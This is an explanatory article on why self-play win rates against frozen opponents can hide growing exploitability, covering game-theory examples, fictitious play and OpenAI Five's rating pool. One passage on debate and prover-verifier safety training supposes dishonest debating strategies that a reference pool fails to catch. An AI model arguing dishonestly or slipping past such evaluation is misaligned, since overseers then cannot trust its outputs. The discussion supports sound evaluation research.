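# Win rates against frozen opponents as misleading evidence of training progress

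## Frozen opponents, win rates and exploitability

In self-play, an AI system learns a competitive task by playing against current or earlier versions of itself. IBM researchers had an early success with this method in 1992, when they built the backgammon program TD-Gammon (DeepMind, *AlphaStar*, 2019). *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the fields where self-play has since produced strategies beyond human expertise. Much of the appeal is that the opponent improves along with the learner, so developers don't need expert opponents. But because the opponent keeps changing, it is hard to tell whether the learner is improving at all.

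Win rate, the share of games won with a draw counted as half a win, is the natural measure to plot during training. But a system playing an exact copy of itself has a win rate of 50%, whatever its skill. *PyTAG* (2024) trained agents on tabletop games, and in most of the games the self-play win rate stayed close to 50% throughout. In tic-tac-toe, the share of outright wins fell almost to zero as the agents improved, because competent players draw. Counting those draws as half wins would bring the win rate back to 50%, which would again give no information about skill.

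Reward, the score that a learning system tries to maximize, has the same defect. OpenAI's *emergent tool use*, on agents that learned to play hide-and-seek, notes that reward can leave it unclear whether the two sides are improving evenly or have stagnated. Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a manual page for developers who train game-playing agents, warns that accumulated reward depends entirely on the opponent's skill. It recommends using a rating instead, a single number for a player's strength that is fitted to game results and "should steadily increase" if training works.

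Developers therefore compare the learner with frozen opponents, which do not learn. A frozen opponent may be a scripted bot or a checkpoint, which is a copy of the system (for a neural network, its weights) saved at one moment of its training. The reference pool is the set of frozen opponents that developers use to measure progress. A held-out opponent is a frozen opponent that they use only for measurement, not for training.

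Checkpoints often serve as both reference opponents and training partners, so the two roles are easy to confuse. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. When a reference pool overlaps with the training partners, a rising win rate may partly reflect practice against those particular opponents. A pool of old checkpoints also preserves strategies that current opponents no longer use.

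The practical case for frozen opponents is still strong. Berner and colleagues regarded play against humans as the ultimate test, but they needed a measurement that could run automatically throughout ten months of training, so they rated each version against a pool of fixed agents of known skill. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) used seven frozen opponents: the game's own "very hard" bot and six reference agents. During training it used only the bot, which took much less computing, and the results helped identify unpromising experiments to drop. *MINDGAMES* (2026) released a frozen pool of top-ranked language-model agents from a 2025 competition in social and strategic games, so that later agents can be compared with that year's entrants without a live match-making server. In all these cases the opponents do not change, so any change in the result comes from the learner or from chance.

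### Best responses and exploitability

Game theory supplies the vocabulary for what such a measurement leaves out. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The game is symmetric if both players have the same strategies available and swapping the players merely swaps the payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example:

| Payoff to the row player | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
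|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A player who always shows rock uses a pure strategy. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, such as one third each to rock, paper and scissors. Write $u(\sigma, \tau)$ for the average payoff to a player using strategy $\sigma$ against an opponent using $\tau$. A best response to $\sigma$ is a strategy with the highest average payoff against it. For example, the best response to "always rock" is "always paper". A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with equal probability.

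Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value $v$, the average payoff that the first player can secure however well the second one plays. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it as the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against a best response. In a symmetric game the value is zero, and the definition reduces to

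$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = -\min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau) = \max_{\tau} u(\tau,\sigma),$$

which is simply what a best response wins from $\sigma$.

"Always rock" has an exploitability of 1, since paper beats it every time. Suppose a player instead shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper is still the best response, winning half the time and losing a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 1/4. The equal mixture has an exploitability of 0. With payoffs of +1, 0 and −1, and a draw counted as half a win, a strategy of exploitability $\varepsilon$ has a worst-case win rate of $(1-\varepsilon)/2$, which is 0%, 37.5% and 50% for the three strategies respectively. The equal mixture also wins only 50% against someone who always shows rock. An unexploitable player doesn't lose on average to anyone, but may beat a weak opponent less often than an exploitable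 specialist would.

Papers calculate exploitability slightly differently, so two published figures for the same play can differ by a factor of two. In poker and other games where the two seats are unequal, Johanson and colleagues average what a best response wins from each seat. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also divides the sum by two. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the undivided sum as well, under the name NashConv.

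The bigger difficulty is computing exploitability. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states. Johanson and colleagues estimated that visiting each one once would take ten years at three billion states per second, and they needed several shortcuts to get an exact answer. No-limit hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, which is too many for any such traversal.

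Researchers who face a game of that size usually train a fresh adversary solely to beat one frozen system. Timbers and colleagues explain that fixing one player's strategy turns the game into an ordinary single-learner problem, so standard methods apply. Training these adversaries can take a lot of computation. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used 27 adversaries, one for each of nine checkpoints in each of three runs, to plot a single curve of exploitability over training. The result is also only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better adversary might have won more.

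Exploitability can also mislead, because players of very different strength can be equally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but the first is better at chess. They suggest also considering how hard the weakness is to find, for example by looking at how much training the adversary needed.

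### Non-transitive games, cycling and forgetting

None of this would matter much if agents could always be ranked in a single order of skill. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) uses a stricter definition, in which every agent has one hidden strength and the outcome between two agents is the difference between their strengths. Under that definition, an agent that does better against one frozen opponent does better against all of them, so it doesn't matter which one the developers pick. The one practical problem is that a win rate cannot rise above 100%, so it stops showing improvement when the opponent is far weaker than the agent.

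In a non-transitive game, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the pure case. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which an agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. They add that few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. For a real game, it therefore matters how large the cyclic part is among the agents that training produces.

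In self-play, each new version learns to beat the last one. Self-play relies on the new version also beating all earlier versions, which follows only if the game is transitive. When it doesn't follow, training can cycle, returning repeatedly to strategies it had already left, or the system can forget how to beat an opponent it once beat. DeepMind describes the two together with an example in which an agent that prefers rock gives way to one that plays paper, then to scissors, then to rock again, and the system ends up "chasing its tail".

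Cycling, however, describes the path that training takes through the space of strategies, while forgetting concerns what the system can do at one point on that path. If each version beats the one before it and training returns to its starting strategy, the system must have forgotten something along the way, because it can now only break even against its original version, which it used to beat. But a system can also forget without cycling. It can move on to new strategies throughout training, never revisit one, and still lose its answer to an opening that its recent partners have stopped playing.

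Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) observed both cycling and forgetting in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*. They trained agents on a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which the players remember the last three rounds, saved 100 checkpoints from each run, and played the checkpoints against one another. With plain self-play, where the learner plays only its current self, the learner cycled. Each checkpoint beat its immediate predecessor, but almost all of them alternated between winning and losing against versions further away. A second learner, trained against the more recent half of its own history, forgot how to beat older checkpoints about as soon as it stopped training against them. It beat the checkpoints inside its training window but lost to those just outside, which its earlier versions had beaten while the window still covered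 them. A third learner, trained against its entire history, beat most of its earlier versions and did not cycle.

The evidence is limited because each matrix comes from a single training run, though the researchers call the behaviour representative of many. With 30 games per pairing, each entry is also uncertain by roughly nine percentage points. The researchers describe the game as highly but not fully cyclic. The experiment shows how self-play can fail, but does not estimate how often it does in chess or StarCraft.

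### Opponents outside the pool

A win rate against a reference pool of $n$ frozen opponents $o_1, \dots, o_n$ is usually an average,

$$\bar{w}(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\sigma, o_i),$$

where $w(\sigma, o_i)$ is the win rate against opponent $o_i$. Taken as a description of those $n$ opponents it is perfectly sound. Developers who report progress usually mean something wider: that the system would also do better against people, against other developers' programs, or against someone who has studied it for weaknesses. These opponents are not in the pool.

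Hernandez and colleagues explain that measuring general improvement would ideally mean averaging an agent's results over every possible opponent. This is intractable in all but toy games, so researchers use a fixed set of opponents instead. That works if the opponents in the set already beat most of the strategies that exist, but the paper notes that researchers rarely justify this assumption formally. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. An observer who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is the better strategy, and no number of further games between the two will correct the mistake, because the observer needs to see scissors played. Timbers and colleagues point out that even the order in which two systems rank can depend on who else is in the population.

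Ding (2026), in *ShuttleArena*, trained badminton-playing agents in a physics simulation and tested them against 30 checkpoints from the same run, with 200 rallies for each pairing. He warns that a policy can improve against the current pool while getting worse against an older style. In parts of his results table, the outcome depends more on the pairing of styles than on which agent trained longer. This is visible because he kept the result for each pairing instead of only the average. The table leaves out any style that none of the 30 checkpoints plays.

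The gap is especially serious where a safety argument depends on equilibrium play. In debate training, two AI systems argue before a judge, and *AI safety via debate* (2018) bases its case on the claim that at every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. It also warns that unstable training might produce agents that learn honesty, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to dishonest play. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the first of Buhl, Pfau and colleagues' four key claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. Prover-verifier training, in which one model writes solutions and another learns to check them, has a similar target. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) alternates rounds of training between the two sides to approximate an equilibrium.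 A high win rate against saved debaters or provers cannot establish that either process reached its equilibrium, because one successful dishonest strategy missing from the pool would show that it had not. Buhl and colleagues propose several checks, including freezing one debater and continuing to train the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that it had not avoided strong strategies during training.

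## Why an average can rise while the worst case falls

An opponent missing from the pool has no effect on a win rate, and an opponent inside a large pool has very little. Suppose a system plays 20 frozen opponents equally often, wins every game against 19 of them and loses every game to the other one. Its average win rate is 19/20, or 95%. More generally, an average of $\bar{w}$ over $n$ opponents guarantees only that

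$$\min_i w(\sigma, o_i) \ge 1 - n(1-\bar{w}).$$

If an agent averages a 95% win rate over ten opponents, its win rate against each one must be at least 50%. Over 20 opponents, it can have the same average while losing every game against one of them. Developers enlarge a pool to make it more representative, but in a larger pool, a low win rate against any single opponent reduces the average less.

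The same arithmetic applies to a trend. Suppose an early checkpoint wins 90% of its games against each of the 20 opponents, and a later one wins 100% against 19 of them and 0% against the last. The gains against the 19 add 9.5 points to the average, and the drop against the last subtracts 4.5. The average win rate therefore rises from 90% to 95%, while the worst win rate against any opponent falls from 90% to zero.

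*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports average and worst-case results for 43 programs, most of them entries to two programming competitions. Each match lasts 1,000 throws, and a program's score is its wins minus its losses. A program named Phasenbott had a higher average score than one named Shofar, 232 compared with 152, but it lost by more against its worst opponent in the pool, 112 compared with 17. With draws counted as half a win, Phasenbott won 62% of throws on average and 44% against its worst opponent, while Shofar won 58% and 49%.

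Even a program's worst result against the pool understated how badly it could be beaten. The researchers also trained learning algorithms against each program separately. On average, the most damaging opponent in the pool achieved only about three quarters as much as the best of these trained opponents.

### Gains on the average that cost the worst case

In the 20-opponent example, the system does not have to lose to the last opponent, but in rock-paper-scissors, a gain against one opponent directly worsens the result against another. Suppose half the frozen opponents always play Rock, a quarter always play Paper and a quarter always play Scissors. If a draw counts as half a win, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability averages 50% against every opponent. A player who always picks Paper beats the Rock players, draws with the Paper players and loses to the Scissors players,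 for an overall win rate of 62.5%.

Now let a player move a fraction $x$ of the way from equal play to pure Paper, by playing Paper with probability $x$ and the equal mixture otherwise. Its win rates are

$$\text{against the pool: } 0.5 + 0.125x, \qquad \text{against Scissors: } 0.5 - 0.5x.$$

| $x$ | Win rate against the pool | Win rate against Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
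| 0.25 | 53.1% | 37.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 56.3% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 0% | 1 |

For each point the player gains on average, it loses four points against Scissors. The average rises in a straight line as the player shifts toward Paper, so a learner rewarded for the average keeps gaining until it plays only Paper. Each step raises the average the developers are plotting but also makes the player more exploitable.

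The average would be no better a measure if a third of the pool played each move. Every strategy, pure or mixed, scores exactly 50% against that pool, so the player's exploitability could rise from 0 to 1 without changing the win rate.

The general reason, according to Lanctot and colleagues, is that maximizing reward against fallible opponents naturally leads to behaviour that others can exploit. How much a player can lose this way depends on the game. A program can study its opponent before committing itself in a match of 1,000 throws, but not when it must choose a single throw in advance. Greenberg, the best of the 43 programs, finished its 1,000-throw matches 288 ahead on average and lost by only about 4 to its toughest opponent.

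### The transitive part and the cyclic part

The split that Balduzzi and colleagues proved, into a transitive part and a cyclic part, takes only a short construction. Write $\phi(a,b)$ for the score of agent $a$ against agent $b$, for instance its win rate minus one half, so that $\phi(b,a) = -\phi(a,b)$. Let $f(a)$ be the average of $\phi(a,b)$ over the whole population of agents $b$. Then

$$\phi(a,b) = \underbrace{f(a) - f(b)}_{\text{transitive part}} + \underbrace{\psi(a,b)}_{\text{cyclic part}},$$

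where $\psi$ is simply whatever the difference in averages fails to explain. Because one agent's win is another's loss, $f$ averages to zero over the population. It follows that $\psi(a,b)$, averaged over all $b$, is zero for every agent $a$. An agent's average score is therefore exactly its transitive part. The cyclic part cancels out of it completely, however large it is.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give a measured case from Go. It involves two variants of DeepMind's program AlphaGo, one with a value network (which estimates who is winning) and one with a policy network (which proposes moves), and an older program, Zen. The value variant beat the policy variant in 70% of games, the policy variant beat Zen in 100%, and Zen beat the value variant in 60%. Applying the split to these three programs gives the following, in percentage points above or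 below an even match:

| Pairing | Win rate of the first program | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | 70% | −6.7 | +26.7 |
| Policy variant against Zen | 100% | +23.3 | +26.7 |
| Zen against value variant | 60% | −16.7 | +26.7 |

The policy variant has the highest average win rate of the three, 65% against the other two, but loses 70% of its games to the value variant. Elo, the rating system used in chess, has the same problem. When the researchers fitted it to eight Go programs, including these three, it predicted that the policy variant would beat the value variant 59% of the time, but the actual figure was 30%. They describe Elo as essentially a uniform average of the log-odds of winning, which leaves out the cyclic part just as an average win rate does.

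However, a large cyclic part does not prove that a cycle exists. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes games where the ranking is consistent but the margins are not additive. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 in 55% of games each, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95%. There is no cycle, and player 1 has the advantage over both opponents. But the average again ranks the wrong player first, giving player 2 70% and player 1 55%, because player 2 beats player 3 by a much larger margin.

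The result also depends on how the game is split. Bertrand and colleagues use a different decomposition, into several components of which at most one is transitive. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) shows that in rare cases this method splits a fully transitive game into only cyclic components. The size of a cyclic part is therefore best read as a measure of how badly one number per player describes the results, and developers need to check who beats whom to establish that a cycle exists.

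The split also shows how small the cyclic part must be before self-play can rely on beating the previous version. If it is zero, $f$ rises with each version and the newest one beats them all. Otherwise, suppose that it never exceeds $c$ in size and that each version beats the one before by at least $m$. Each step then raises $f$ by at least $m - c$. Over two steps $f$ rises by at least $2(m-c)$, and the cyclic part can take away at most $c$, so the newest version scores at least

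$$2(m - c) - c = 2m - 3c$$

against the version two steps back. This is positive if $m$ is more than one and a half times $c$, and under that condition the lead over still older versions is larger. In rock-paper-scissors the whole game is cyclic, so $m = c$ and the bound is $-c$. That is what happens when Scissors, which beat Paper, which beat Rock, meets Rock again.

The condition is demanding. It is easiest to apply in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance of winning, 1 to 73% and −1 to 27%. If the cyclic part can reach 1, each version must beat its predecessor in about 82% of games for the guarantee to apply. If each version wins only 55% of games against its predecessor, the guarantee applies only if the cyclic part can shift an even match no further than about 53 to 47. When the condition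 fails, training may still produce versions that beat all their predecessors, but a version's win rate against its immediate predecessor is no longer enough to prove this.

### Rising skill and a growing weakness

Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game as their example of a purely cyclic game. Each agent is a point in a disc, and the score between two agents is the product of their distances from the centre, multiplied by the sine of the angle between them. An agent beats any agent less than half a turn to one side of it and loses to any agent less than half a turn to the other. Three agents at the same distance from the centre and a third of a turn apart play rock-paper-scissors. Their games are close to even near the centre and become more predictable further out. An agent at the exact centre draws with everyone.

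Self-play cycles here. The best response to any agent away from the centre is at the rim, a quarter-turn ahead. If self-play starts from an agent at the rim, the first new version beats the original, the second is directly opposite and only draws with it, the third loses to it, and the fourth is the original again.

Adding a skill term gives a simple model of a game with both parts. Let each agent $a$ have a skill $s_a$, a distance from the centre $r_a$ and an angle $\theta_a$, and let the log-odds that $a$ beats $b$ be

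$$s_a - s_b + r_a r_b \sin(\theta_a - \theta_b).$$

The angle represents an agent's style, and the distance represents how heavily the agent depends on that style. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* fitted a formula of this kind to the eight Go programs, and the formula correctly predicted the favourite in all three pairings of the cycle above.

In this example, the pool has four frozen opponents with skill 0 and distance 1, spaced a quarter-turn apart, with one at the player's own angle. Against that opponent and the one directly opposite, the sine is zero, so the player's log-odds of winning are $s$. They are $s + r$ against the opponent a quarter-turn behind and $s - r$ against the one a quarter-turn ahead. Training raises the player's skill and distance from the centre together, from $(s, r) = (0, 1)$ to $(2, 3)$ to $(4, 5)$. The last column of the table adds an opponent from outside the pool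 that also has distance 1 and sits a quarter-turn ahead, but is as skilled as the player.

| Player's $(s, r)$ | Same or opposite angle | Quarter-turn behind | Quarter-turn ahead | Pool average | Equally skilled counter-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 50% | 73% | 27% | 50% | 27% |
| (2, 3) | 88% | 99% | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| (4, 5) | 98% | nearly 100% | 27% | 81% | 0.7% |

The player becomes more skilled, and its average win rate rises from 50% to 81%. Its worst win rate in the pool stays at 27% because the gain in skill and the growing weakness cancel out. Against the equally skilled counter-strategy, the player has no skill advantage to offset the weakness, so its log-odds of winning are $-r$ and its win rate falls from 27% to under 1%.

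A slightly faster rise in skill would hide even more. If the player went through $(0, 1)$, $(3, 3)$ and $(6, 5)$, its average would go from 50% to 85% to 93%. Its minimum win rate in the pool, which some researchers report beside the average, would go from 27% to 50% to 73%. Its results against equally skilled counter-strategies would be exactly as bad as before. Old checkpoints are weak opponents for a system that has improved a lot, so it can beat them even when they play styles that counter it.

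The model shows only that these trends can occur together, not that training usually raises $r$ along with $s$. In some games the cyclic part shrinks as players improve. If $r$ stayed at 1 while skill rose, the player would still win 27% of its games against an equally skilled counter-strategy, and its rising average would reflect improvement with no new weakness.

### Best responses to the past

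Training against every earlier version seems like a natural remedy, because a learner that forgets how to beat an old opponent will lose training games to it. The classical form is fictitious play, which Brown published in 1951 as a way for a computer to find equilibria. In each round, both players choose a best response to the mixture of everything the opponent has played so far. In self-play, this means each new player is a best response to the mixture of all its predecessors. Zhang and colleagues describe the modern version, fictitious self-play, in which the learner trains against past versions picked uniformly at random.

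Each new player in this scheme scores at least 50% against its predecessors, by construction. The mixture of predecessors would score exactly 50% against itself, and a best response can't do worse than that. In a symmetric game with payoffs of +1, 0 and −1, the new player's win rate is in fact

$$\frac{1 + \varepsilon}{2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the exploitability of the mixture it trained against. A win rate of 75% against the past therefore measures how exploitable the past was. It contains no information about how exploitable the new player is. If training is working, this win rate should fall towards 50%.

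Rock-paper-scissors shows both the rising average and the falling worst case. Suppose the first player always plays Rock, and each new player repeats the previous player's move whenever two moves would do equally well. The table shows the position each time the move changes.

| Predecessors | Rock, Paper, Scissors among them | New player | Its win rate against them | Exploitability of the mixture | Exploitability of the new player |
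|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | Scissors | 75% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1, 3, 6 | Rock | 65% | 0.3 | 1 |
| 19 | 10, 3, 6 | Paper | 61% | 0.21 | 1 |
| 31 | 10, 15, 6 | Scissors | 58% | 0.16 | 1 |
| 46 | 10, 15, 21 | Rock | 57% | 0.13 | 1 |

The mixture slowly approaches equal play, but the newest player is always a pure strategy, so it loses every game to its counter. The last Rock in the table wins more games than it loses against its predecessors overall, but loses every game to the 15 Papers among them.

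The cycle also slows down, which makes it easy to mistake for convergence. In this example, each run of identical players is longer than the last. The mixture's exploitability falls to 0.01 only after nearly 7,000 players, and by then the same move comes up about 200 times in a row. A developer comparing the last 100 checkpoints might see no change in strategy. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) derives the same pattern from a different starting point, with runs of 8, 9 and 10 moves in one lap, then 11, 12 and 13 in the next.

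Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved the same result for a family of generalized rock-paper-scissors games with three or more strategies, where both players start from the same strategy. Once the cycle begins, fictitious play runs through the pure strategies in a fixed order forever. The average of play still converges to equilibrium, at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

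For two-player zero-sum games, Robinson proved in 1951 that the average converges, but her proof allows convergence to be extremely slow. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the square-root rate always holds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this even when no ties occur. Abernethy and colleagues then constructed, for every whole number $k$ from 2 up, a game where the gap to equilibrium shrinks only as $t^{-1/k}$ after $t$ rounds. Halving the gap takes about four times as many rounds when $k$ is 2, 16 times as many when $k$ is 4, and over 1,000 times as many when $k$ is 10. The game for $k = 4$ needs only 20 actions per player. Outside zero-sum games, even the average may fail to converge. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts how Shapley found a variation on rock-paper-scissors in 1964 where fictitious play never reaches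 an equilibrium.

The guarantee therefore applies only to the mixture of all versions. To use it, developers would have to keep the old versions and pick one at random for each game, or train a single network to imitate the mixture. The theorem doesn't cover the latest checkpoint on its own. In practice that checkpoint may be much better than the theory requires, because a neural network usually moves towards a best response in small steps rather than jumping to a pure strategy. The full-history learner of Hernandez and colleagues did well in this respect.

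Other methods weight the predecessors unequally. The double oracle method keeps a growing population of strategies, finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to that population, and adds a best response to that equilibrium. In Zhang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors example, the population starts with only Rock, and the method adds Paper. The restricted equilibrium then puts all its weight on Paper, so the method adds Scissors and arrives at the equal mixture. The method always reaches an equilibrium of the full game eventually, but developers have to stop early in large games, and the mixture can get worse before it reaches equilibrium.

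*Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) gives a small game where this happens. Each player starts with one strategy, and a best response gains 1 against it. The method adds that best response to the population. Because the new strategy beats the old one, the restricted equilibrium puts all its weight on the new strategy. But a third strategy, not yet in the population, gains 2 against the new one, so the exploitability of each player's mixture has doubled. Although the old strategy loses to the new one, keeping it in the mixture limits how much the third strategy can gain. The least exploitable mixture of the two gives the old strategy a weight of two thirds, and a best response gains only 2/3 against that mixture.

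## How the frozen opponents are chosen

A reference pool can reveal a weakness only if it contains an opponent that exploits the weakness and the system plays that opponent. Both conditions depend on decisions that developers often make for convenience: whose systems to freeze, how far apart to space them, how to divide the games among them, and when to stop using them.

### Own checkpoints and outside opponents

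Developers often build the pool from the system's own checkpoints, which are easy to save and cover every skill level reached during training. Sometimes they have no alternative. *Impartial Games* (2022) trained agents to play Nim, a game of removing counters from heaps, for which there was no established program with a rating. Each new agent therefore started with a rating of 1,000 and played every agent already stored from the run. The ratings generally rose during training, but they were relative to other agents from the same run, so they could not be compared with ratings from elsewhere.

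One outside program is enough to fix that problem. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) rated successive versions of DeepMind's AlphaZero in a tournament that included one established program. For chess, this was Stockfish, whose published rating anchored the scale. However, a single outside program adds only one new style of play to the pool.

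A developer who uses an outside program as the opponent must also choose the test settings. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compared three late checkpoints of a chess program against Stockfish at two settings. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the program's rating rose by 16 points when it searched 64 times per move, but fell by 52 points when it searched 400 times per move against a stronger setting of Stockfish. A developer who had run only the first test would have seen a steady rise, although each rating is based on only 100 games, so either change could be due to chance.

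In some games, testing an agent against opponents it didn't train against reveals a decline. In *PillagerBench* (2025), researchers had TactiCrafter, a language-model agent for team contests in Minecraft, play 20 episodes against an identical copy of itself, and tested its checkpoints against the benchmark's built-in opponents. In a scenario called Mushroom War, its average points difference improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 episodes. In another, Dash & Dine, it fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20. According to the researchers, the opponent's strategy matters little in Mushroom War, so more efficient play helps against anyone, whereas in Dash & Dine the agent had specialized against itself. The samples are small because each checkpoint played one episode against each built-in opponent, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times.

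Which checkpoint is strongest can also depend on whether the opponent comes from inside or outside the pool. In *BRExIt*, Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022) froze copies of one agent for the board game Connect4 after 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 training games, to use as test opponents. Later copies consistently beat earlier ones over 1,000 games per pairing. But the systems they planned to test used tree search, which plans by simulating many continuations of a game, so they also measured how many simulations a simple search player needed to win 80% of its games against each copy. It needed 95 against the 200,000-game copy and only 79 against each of the others.

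The copy that lost to both its successors was the hardest for the search player to beat. The researchers labelled it "strong" and the 600,000-game copy "weak". They dropped the 400,000-game copy, which was no harder for the search player than the 600,000-game copy and lost to it head to head. They suspect that the youngest copy's erratic play disrupted the shallow plans of a search player with few simulations. A gap of 16 simulations in one training run is modest. But Connect4 is a highly transitive game and the agent had trained against its whole history, so a ranking based on its own checkpoints should have been more trustworthy here than in most games.

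Dropping opponents is risky because a later version of the learner may lose to one the developers have discarded, and they will not find out. In their comparison of self-play algorithms, Hernandez and colleagues suggest that developers could remove dominated or redundant policies from a pool of past versions. But a policy that looks dominated has only done worse against the players measured so far.

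Some researchers write their opponents to a specification instead. For rock-paper-scissors, *From Player to Master* (2026) used opponents that follow fixed sequences, react to the last move or apply longer counter-patterns. The held-out opponents have the same strategic aims as the training opponents but respond to different triggers. The researchers then fitted Elo ratings to check that both groups covered a broad range of difficulty. This check does not measure variety. A player who always shows rock has the same Elo rating as one who always shows paper or one who always shows scissors, so a pool could lose one of the three without a visible gap in its ratings.

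### OpenAI's Dota 2 pool

For their published results on OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues used a pool of 83 reference agents. Most came from the system's own training history, and some of the weaker ones came from smaller experiments. The agents played many games against one another, and the researchers rated them with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo. Ratings ran from 0 for random play to 254 for the version that beat the world champions. A difference of 8.3 points corresponds to a win rate of about 80%. A scripted bot that could beat beginners but not amateurs scored around 105.

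To rate a new version, OpenAI had it play 750 games against reference agents, which produced a new rating about every two hours. With that many games, chance moves a win rate near 50% by less than four percentage points either way. OpenAI held the reference agents' ratings constant and updated only the new version's. This put ratings taken months apart on the same scale and avoided replaying the whole pool, but any error in a reference agent's rating carried over into the ratings that relied on it. Each new version started from its predecessor's final rating, which helped OpenAI find suitable opponents quickly.

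OpenAI tried to avoid games against agents more than 10 points away, where the expected win rate is below 15% or above 85%, because lopsided games reveal little about a rating. In Elo-type models, the information from one game is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the expected win rate. This is 0.25 for an even game and about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%, so one even game gives about as much information as 25 games against an opponent expected to lose 99% of the time.

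The drawback of the rule is that strong versions never play old opponents. If the 83 agents were evenly spaced, they would be about three points apart, and a version rated 250 would play only the four or five agents rated 240 or higher. Its rating would imply that it beats an agent rated 150 almost every time, but no game would test this. If it had lost the ability to counter a strategy that only old agents use, its rating would stay the same. The rule relies on skill being transitive, but it excludes the games that could show that it isn't.

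A softer rule keeps most of the saving. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) tested versions of the Go program KataGo against randomly chosen networks from Leela Zero, a separate project, pairing them with frequency proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the expected win rate. An opponent that should lose 99% of the time still gets about 4% as many games as an even opponent. That is enough to notice forgetting, because if a version loses 10 out of 20 games against such an opponent, chance is not a plausible explanation.

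OpenAI Five's training, unlike its rating games, had a mechanism for bringing back old opponents that started to beat the learner again. In a fifth of training games, the learner played past versions of itself, each with a score that determined how often it was picked. The system lowered an opponent's score when the learner won and left it unchanged when the learner lost, with larger reductions for opponents it rarely picked. On average, each score therefore fell at a rate proportional to the learner's win rate against that opponent. If an old version started winning again, its score would hold steady while the others fell, and the learner would gradually play it more often.

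Berner and colleagues warn of a different distortion, in which changes to the game inflated newer agents' ratings. During the ten months of training, the game's publisher updated Dota 2, and OpenAI added new heroes and actions. Agents from different periods had to play each other on a single version of the game, so OpenAI upgraded the old agents' code to run on the new version, but those agents had never trained on it.

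OpenAI's published rating curve uses the final version of the game throughout. OpenAI describes the curve as biased against earlier models and believes this bias contributed to a bend about three-quarters of the way through the run's computation. Around that point, it moved to a major new version of the game and gave the system control of "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero. An opponent with frozen weights can therefore get weaker when the game changes, and this can account for part of a rising win rate.

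This problem did not affect human teams in the same way, since they could adapt to each new version. In August 2018, three strong teams won four of their five games against OpenAI Five, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days to see whether creative play could consistently exploit it. It played 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of 7,257 games, while 29 teams won the other 42. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human side abandoned the game lowers the win rate only from 99.4% to 99.0%.

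These results support the large gain in skill that the ratings showed. They are weaker evidence about the worst case, because the teams averaged just over two games each and had only four days to look for weaknesses. Even so, at least one team must have won more than once.

### Spacing and practice opponents

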